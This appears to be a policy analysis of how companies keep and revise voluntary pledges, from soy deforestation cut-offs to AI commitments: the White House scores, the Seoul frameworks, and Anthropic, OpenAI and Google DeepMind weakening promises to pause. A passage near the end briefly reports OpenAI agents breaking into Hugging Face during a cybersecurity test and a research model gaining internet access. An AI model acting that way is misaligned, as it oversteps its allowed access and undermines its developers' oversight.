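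Stigler and colleagues don't think companies should drop their pledges. They expect pledges to matter more when prices rise or governments relax their rules, because growers will then have more reason to clear forest. This is plausible, since the Soy Moratorium reduced clearing and began when farmers were still clearing a lot of forest. But it remains a hypothesis for palm oil, where prices began to rise in 2021 and clearing didn't increase the following year.

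### How Cargill changed its dates

If a company moves its cut-off date forward, as the moratorium's members once did, its results improve even if no farmer does anything differently.

Cargill's *ESG Report 2023* (2023) estimated how much of the company's soy came from land not cleared since 2008. Its *2024 Impact Report* (2024) used 2020 as the cutoff instead.

| Share of soy reported as free of deforestation and conversion | Counted from 2008 (2023 report) | Counted from 2020 (2024 report) |
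|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 94% | 99.3% |
| Bolivia | 73% | 96.3% |
| Paraguay | 96% | 99.8% |
| Argentina | 98% | 99.8% |
| Uruguay | 100% | 100% |

The investigative outlet Repórter Brasil exposed the change. Mongabay's *Cargill weakens Amazon no-deforestation vow, raising concerns about wider backslide* reports that Brazil's new figure would have been 94% with the old date, but that is the figure from the previous report, not a recalculation for the same year. The new date probably explains much of Brazil's increase, because Cargill had already mapped all its direct suppliers there. In Bolivia, Cargill had also expanded its mapping from 75% of its direct supply to all of it, which could account for part of the 23-point increase.

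Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil accused Cargill of giving itself permission to buy soy from millions of hectares cleared after 2008. Cargill replied that it had changed only the date used in its reporting, to match market practice and a planned European law, and that its buying policies were the same, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cargill's response to the alleged exit from the Soy Moratorium*. The new reporting date didn't by itself permit such purchases, but readers could no longer tell from the headline figure whether Cargill was respecting the 2008 date in the Amazon.

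Cargill then also changed its buying rule. It had promised in November 2023 that all its soy from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay would be free of deforestation and conversion by the end of 2025. In its 2025 report, it set the cut-off date for land clearing in those countries at 1 January 2025, with effect from January 2026, but kept July 2008 for the Amazon. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cargill responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report*, Cargill has since written that the industry's participation in "this initiative", apparently the moratorium, has ended, so the 2008 date may no longer apply.

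The late cut-off makes the promise much easier to keep outside the Amazon. At the start of 2026, only soy from land cleared during 2025 could break it, and farmers seldom plant soy so soon after clearing land. Cargill could therefore begin with close to 100% compliance, however much forest and savanna its suppliers had cleared between 2020 and 2024. The promise will become harder to keep as more of the land cleared after the cut-off becomes ready for soy. WWF's *Deforestation and Conversion-Free Soy Traders' Assessment 2025* (2025) requires traders' commitments to have a cut-off no later than 2020, so Cargill's new date is four years too late.

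### Fulfilled, undated and dormant pledges

In 2015 Bunge promised deforestation-free supply chains worldwide, including soy from indirect suppliers. It has since declared the pledge fulfilled. As evidence, Bunge's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) cites complete monitoring and traceability to the farm in "priority areas" of Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay.

This evidence covers less than the promise does. Bunge belongs to the Soft Commodities Forum, a group of large traders that at first focused on selected municipalities in the Cerrado. Up to a third of the clearing linked to soy in the Cerrado took place outside those municipalities, according to the 2022 study of indirect suppliers. The forum has since widened its work to the whole Cerrado, according to WBCSD's *Soft Commodities Forum 2025 Annual Report* (2025), but Bunge's claim still refers to priority areas.

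Knowing which farm grew the soy also doesn't show that the farm cleared no land. In 2017/18 Bunge's monitoring flagged 98 farms for deforestation, and the company suspended nine of them. To support its claim, Bunge would need to publish how many farms it flags now and whether it still buys from them.

Other pledges never require the company to declare success or failure. Of the six company pledges in the 2020 soy study, four had no cut-off date. Amaggi set no deadline, promising a deforestation-free supply chain "in the shortest time possible". The researchers also reviewed the companies' policies, partly using assessments from Forest 500, a tracker run by the environmental group Global Canopy. Outside the Amazon, they found no pledge with a transparent system for monitoring or enforcement.

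A pledge becomes dormant when its deadline passes and the company doesn't report whether it succeeded. Dormant pledges are easy to overlook because the company may still publish a long sustainability report on other goals. Forest Trends' *Commitments in Country* (2020) defines a pledge as any public company statement on matters such as certified goods, traceability or deforestation targets. Under such a broad definition, a company could keep reporting on its certified purchases while its promise to end deforestation went dormant. A tracker would notice only if it followed each promise separately.

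When a company changes how it measures deforestation, its older pledges can remain hard to judge. In 2014, Cargill pledged to halve deforestation in its supply chain by 2020. Its newer figures count only clearing after 2020, so they can't show whether it kept the pledge.

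## The 2023 White House AI commitments: scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers could check soy and palm oil pledges against satellite images and customs records, which the companies didn't control. Anyone checking the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 has had little evidence except what the companies publish about themselves.

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as Ayyub and Shakil (2024) reported in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*.

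The table lists the eight commitments. Its other two columns come from Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, who turned the commitments into yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
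| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 3 | 17% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Publish what each major new model can do, its limits and its proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

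The White House assigned nobody to monitor these promises, and companies didn't have to report on how they were keeping them. The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected the commitments to provide "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. But a later comparison of ways to govern AI, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rates voluntary commitments by leading developers as the weakest design in its sample, partly because companies can revise them on their own.

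### Which models the promises cover

Where a July commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, but didn't make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the promises would cover more models every year. If it meant the date of release, the promises would never cover models from a company that always trailed the leader.

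The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This makes the promises meaningful for companies such as Adobe, whose models might never lead the industry.

The September version is also weaker in places. The July signers promised that their red-teaming would give significant attention to a list of risks, including whether a model could copy itself. The September signers promised this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The exception makes sense for a company that makes an image generator, but it means the companies didn't all make the same promise.

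### From eight commitments to one percentage

Wang and colleagues scored the companies in four steps:

1. They divided the text into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage from the commitments, and wrote criteria for a yes.
2. They collected documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They also ran an AI search for each company and indicator and read the pages it found.
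3. Two of them separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Where they disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a final score.
4. They divided each company's yeses by 30.

The third commitment, on model weights, has three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need the weights for their jobs. The measures have to protect the weights specifically, so general good practice in cybersecurity doesn't count.

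OpenAI passed two of the three. It had described secure research environments that protect its weights and an internal service that controls access to them, but Wang and colleagues found nothing about insider threats. Across the eight commitments, in the order of the table, OpenAI scored 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 25 out of 30, or 83.3%.

Each indicator has the same weight, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the companies' average score would be 49% instead of 53%.

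The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. About half the final scores are yeses, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They attribute the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail the companies had published.

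Some of the final scores are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI failed the indicator on reporting limitations because its o1 report details several safety challenges but doesn't describe the model's limits comprehensively. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. Readers can find such cases only because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, which few of the egg and forest pledge trackers do.

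### Who scored well

The average score was 53%, although the abstract of the final paper gives 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, a yes on four of the 30 indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic depends on a single judgement, whereas Apple trails Anthropic by 20 indicators.

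The top six companies are the six that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. They received some of those points for membership itself, which Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Without those two indicators, the members would still have led by about 73% to 42%.

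Early signers also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. But six of the seven early signers are the forum's members, so the two groups are almost identical. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July, never joined the forum and scored 37%, below the September average. One company isn't enough to show whether signing early made the difference, but Inflection's score doesn't suggest that it did.

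The forum might also help its members comply, and it has published technical reports partly for that purpose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate scoring of AI developers, likewise found that forum members had similar scores. It reports no evidence that the forum coordinates what members disclose, but says the forum may coordinate how they meet voluntary commitments. The members also share many other traits that could explain the similar scores.

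### Points for commitments that don't apply

Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, the highest average for any commitment, but default scores raised that figure. Eight of the 16 companies had flagship models that didn't produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default, as many as Apple earned in total. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

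Default points also affect the average for the security of model weights, the lowest of any commitment. The paper's headline average is 17%, with 11 companies at zero, including Palantir, which sells data analysis software. In the detailed scores, however, Palantir passes all three indicators by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Counting those passes raises the average to 23%, which is still the lowest, and leaves ten companies at zero.

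Half of Palantir's 14 points are for commitments that don't apply to it. Leaving out every judgement that a company passed by default would lower the average across all companies from 53% to about 50%, and Palantir's score from 47% to 30%.

### What a zero shows

As with the trust and safety teams, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence. Only the sixth commitment is a promise to publish reports, although the first adds that companies will describe their red-teaming procedures in those reports. A company could fully keep most of the other promises without telling the public anything.

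Companies also have the best reason to say little about security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed account of how a company watches for insider threats could help an insider avoid detection. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about how well companies guard their weights, though it is much better evidence that the public can't tell.

Meta's zero on security is particularly hard to interpret. The commitment covers only unreleased weights, and Meta lets anyone download the weights of some of its most advanced models, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in 2023. For those models, the commitment applies only until release.

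Two parts of the scoring require more than some companies promised. One concerns the fourth commitment, which lets a company either set up a bounty or prize for people who find flaws in its models or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so a company that did only one, as Google did, scores 50% even though it arguably kept its promise in full. If either option had been enough, eight of the 16 companies would have passed, and the average would be 50% instead of 34%.

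The second case concerns red-teaming. One indicator required companies to cover every risk on the July list, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. The eight companies that signed in September all failed, although they had promised to cover only the risks relevant to their models. Some of those eight zeros may be fair, but Adobe was scored on an image generator, so its zero is weak evidence that it broke its pledge.

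### What a one shows

A yes can also be misleading. Salesforce passed the indicator on protecting children because of its role in a task force against child sexual abuse material, but the source for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. The commitment can't have caused Salesforce to join the task force.

Other companies earned points on thin evidence. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each received the point for external red-teaming because they took part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. They had promised a "detailed" testing regime for all major releases within the scope of the commitments, and taking part in one event shows at most that they had started.

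Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even if they were doing something else that undermined it. Meta scored a one for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. This rule is at least consistent, since weighing everything a company does for and against children would have required many more judgements. But a one means only that the company has taken a step in the right direction, and it may not be meeting the goal overall.

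*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, acknowledges a similar problem. Scoring documents at face value can underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them.

### Why the researchers scored public documents anyway

Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the commitments were prominent public promises from companies that say they support transparency. They also argue that most companies could publish more without harming their business or security. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one developer had published enough to pass, so the others could presumably do the same.

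This is a good argument for expecting companies to disclose more. The scores are most useful as a measure of how much of the White House commitments an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, which was about half.

The companies' own claims are another reason to insist on documents. Eight companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers had already credited this material under public reporting, and for information sharing they wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bounty programme but didn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems.

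### Two checks from July 2024

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review examined the commitments before Wang and colleagues did. On the first anniversary, she asked the seven original signers what they had done about each one, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, her article found investment in safety research and progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI policy, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought they were "nowhere near" good governance, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok*.

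Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, but their scores for the same seven companies rank some commitments differently. The seven average 57% on red-teaming, 75% on sharing information, 71% on rewards for reporting flaws and 76% on public reporting. The criteria probably explain much of the difference, because a company could earn points for sharing information by joining the right organisation, while its red-teaming had to cover every risk on a list.

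The second check was *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought even these programmes arguably complied, because the commitment was so vague.

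Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties because they judged that the programme included such problems. They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so a change to the programme after Transformer's article doesn't explain the disagreement. Either one of them misread the programme, or they distinguished differently between flaws in a model and flaws in the surrounding software.

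The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming in the later study, which scored a newer model, o1. The study excluded press reports, so it would not have counted this account even if it had scored GPT-4o.

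### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend precise, targeted commitments that the public can verify. More precise wording would have reduced the disagreements between scorers. Targeting would have removed most of the default points, since Palantir, for example, has no model weights and would not have promised to protect them. The White House partly followed this approach in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

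For verification, they suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it has done on each commitment and saying whether it did anything it wouldn't have done otherwise. A due date would make it easier to notice when a company hasn't reported, as it does with egg pledges. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the pledge changed what the company did, because only the company knows its earlier plans, and it has an incentive to credit the pledge. Asking for the date each action began would help, since readers could then exclude anything that started before the company signed.

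The closest example is a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies copy it, but note that it doesn't show whether Anthropic has met any particular standard. A company can also edit its own website at any time. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its site, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour them.

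## The Seoul commitments and the rewriting of company safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release. The White House commitments, which nine of the sixteen had also signed, did not require this. The other seven were xAI, the French developer Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

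Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. The company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

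Outsiders can easily check the promise to publish, which has named signatories, a date and a document that anyone can read. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not on who would assess this. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained the change.

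The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. At the first of these summits, six months earlier, four leading developers had agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so.

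### Who published a framework

| What the company published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework in time for the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft in time, and the full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

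The last two rows come from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four more companies have joined the commitments since Seoul. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax hadn't by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026.

The deadline seems to have mattered a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in March and the same twelve in December. Egg companies that miss their deadline often finish in the year or two after it. Among the AI companies, only xAI did anything comparable. It had given itself three months to replace its draft and took more than six.

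The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic's missing web page, graded the companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, probably the six in the last two rows of the table. The grades reflect one group's opinion of how good each policy is, whereas METR's list records only whether a policy exists.

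In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all three. By this test, ten of the original sixteen companies had fallen short. The Midas Project had also counted ten, but its ten included Meta. METR's comparison is generous because it counts a vague condition for halting the same as a firm one.

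### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can meet the duty to publish a safety framework with one that it may relax when its rivals are less careful. Google DeepMind released a new version of its framework days before the Paris summit, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much protection is worth paying for.

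OpenAI added a more detailed clause in April 2025, under which it may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

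Suppose a rival releases a model with almost no safeguards that can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and OpenAI has a similar model that it hasn't managed to secure to its own standard. OpenAI could argue that releasing its model adds little danger because amateurs can already use the rival's, and go ahead with safeguards only somewhat better than the rival's.

Whether that would break the Seoul commitments depends on how OpenAI defines its thresholds. The commitments include no exception for what competitors do. But signatories may define thresholds using "estimates of risk" and "other relevant risk factors", so a company could count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. Each unsafe release by a rival would then reduce the risk that counts toward the company's threshold. This is a strained reading of a promise about intolerable risk, but the text doesn't exclude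 it.

These clauses also make the whole industry's standard depend on its least careful member. If three companies each promise only to stay a little safer than the worst developer with a comparable model, one reckless release can loosen all three frameworks at once. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals are doing less, mostly from what those rivals publish.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

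Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

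Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that developers of a model that could automate AI research make their systems secure enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security.

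Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
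| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise to pause would matter most. The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

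Anthropic's reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The soy trade partly supports this argument, since a farmer turned away by one trader could sell to another unless nearly every trader followed the same rule.

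According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be relied on. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disagreed in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

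Both sides are partly right. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and it wrote that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind. But the promise was weaker than it appeared, because the company could withdraw it before it became hard to keep. The timing also gives the critics some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered stricter requirements, though not necessarily a pause.

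Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress toward the goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

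Later changes were smaller but not trivial. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026 and the latest in the changelog, instead promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give other regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because of the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

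The same update changed when a model counts as able to automate AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, progress as a whole must also speed up. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its present speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady. AI would be doubling the rate of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That argument is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway progress, but the change also narrows the circumstances in which the promises in the table apply.

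### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards and could release only models that scored "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced that rule with one that sorts models by capability and bars the release of a model with "High" capability until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The two rules could lead to the same decision, but the second has no published scale for what counts as sufficient.

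OpenAI added its clause about rivals at the same time. It reasoned that an unsafe release by another developer would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could achieve less. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts the clause as a rollback of OpenAI's commitments. The clause is still stricter than Google's because it sets conditions and requires OpenAI to announce any use of it.

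The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also covers fewer risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. A company can comply with such a framework while a risk it no longer tracks gets worse.

In August 2026 OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Under Altman's broad 2024 wording, this would presumably count towards the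 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised for safety.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level, so it was rewriting its framework just as its strictest rules applied for the first time. Under the 2025 version, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, not just before release. Anyone judging how OpenAI handled Astra needs both that version and its replacement.

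The changes OpenAI has announced so far mostly add safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This partly addresses a criticism in the Future of Life Institute's July index that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use.

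OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company can evidently stop on its own after an incident, even if its framework has a clause about rivals. But an eleven-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

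Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that if a model reached a danger threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold, or take other measures. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that later versions had "effectively voided" this promise. METR nevertheless counted version 3.0, from September 2025, among the frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

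The two judgements can both be right, because METR records whether a condition is present, while the reviewer considered whether it would bind the company. The reviewer may also have been judging version 3.1, which Google published in April 2026, after METR's comparison. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no single AI company can slow down without regulation, much the same reason that Anthropic gave.

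In other respects, Google has broadened its framework, which now covers harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' wishes. Version 3.1 also has a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Comparing versions by the number of topics covered would show steady improvement, but comparing only the promise to stop would show a decline.

### The July 2026 review

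Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on 7 July that AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". It attributes the finding to a new third-party review, almost certainly the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which the press covered that day. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes the index about twice a year.

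The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Most came from public documents. The institute also surveyed the companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

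| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage. The C is consistent with how the institute rounds other scores down, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

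The index's main finding about commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks METR had counted as having thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. The index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

"Quietly" describes the retreat badly in Anthropic's case. It announced version 3.0 and argued for the change at length.

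The grades hardly show that Anthropic dropped its best-known promise. Anthropic has the best grade for its framework, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its overall grade is a C+, as it was in the previous edition. The experts graded the quality of each company's current practices, and Anthropic's policy is still the most detailed.

xAI seems to have left a weak framework unchanged rather than weakened it, which still falls short of what it promised in Seoul. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but noted that it hadn't specified what would follow if a model crossed one. Seven months later the reviewers made the same complaint about the same framework, which dates from August 2025.

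Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised, since Meta published one while it too was releasing open models.

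Axios also points out that several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Those worries could well have lowered the grades, particularly for preventing human extinction, where no company got more than a D+. They matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the old and new frameworks. As with the White House scores, the experts could judge only what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges it can't verify the companies' claims.

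Shortly before the index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the index, each company would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### Late and missing system cards

A framework sets out what a company will test for, and a system card or model card reports what the company found in a particular model. The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, but they didn't specify when.

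This gap led to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. Google said the March release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

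The delay doesn't show that Google tested the model late, and the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication. But the public was using the model without knowing the test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's main danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). It did reach an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, which led Google to test more often and speed up its safeguards.

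Other developers have also published late or not at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card about six weeks later. In each of these cases the company could dispute that it owed a card on the day of release. When the duty applies depends on terms such as "experimental" and "frontier," and the companies decide which models those terms cover.

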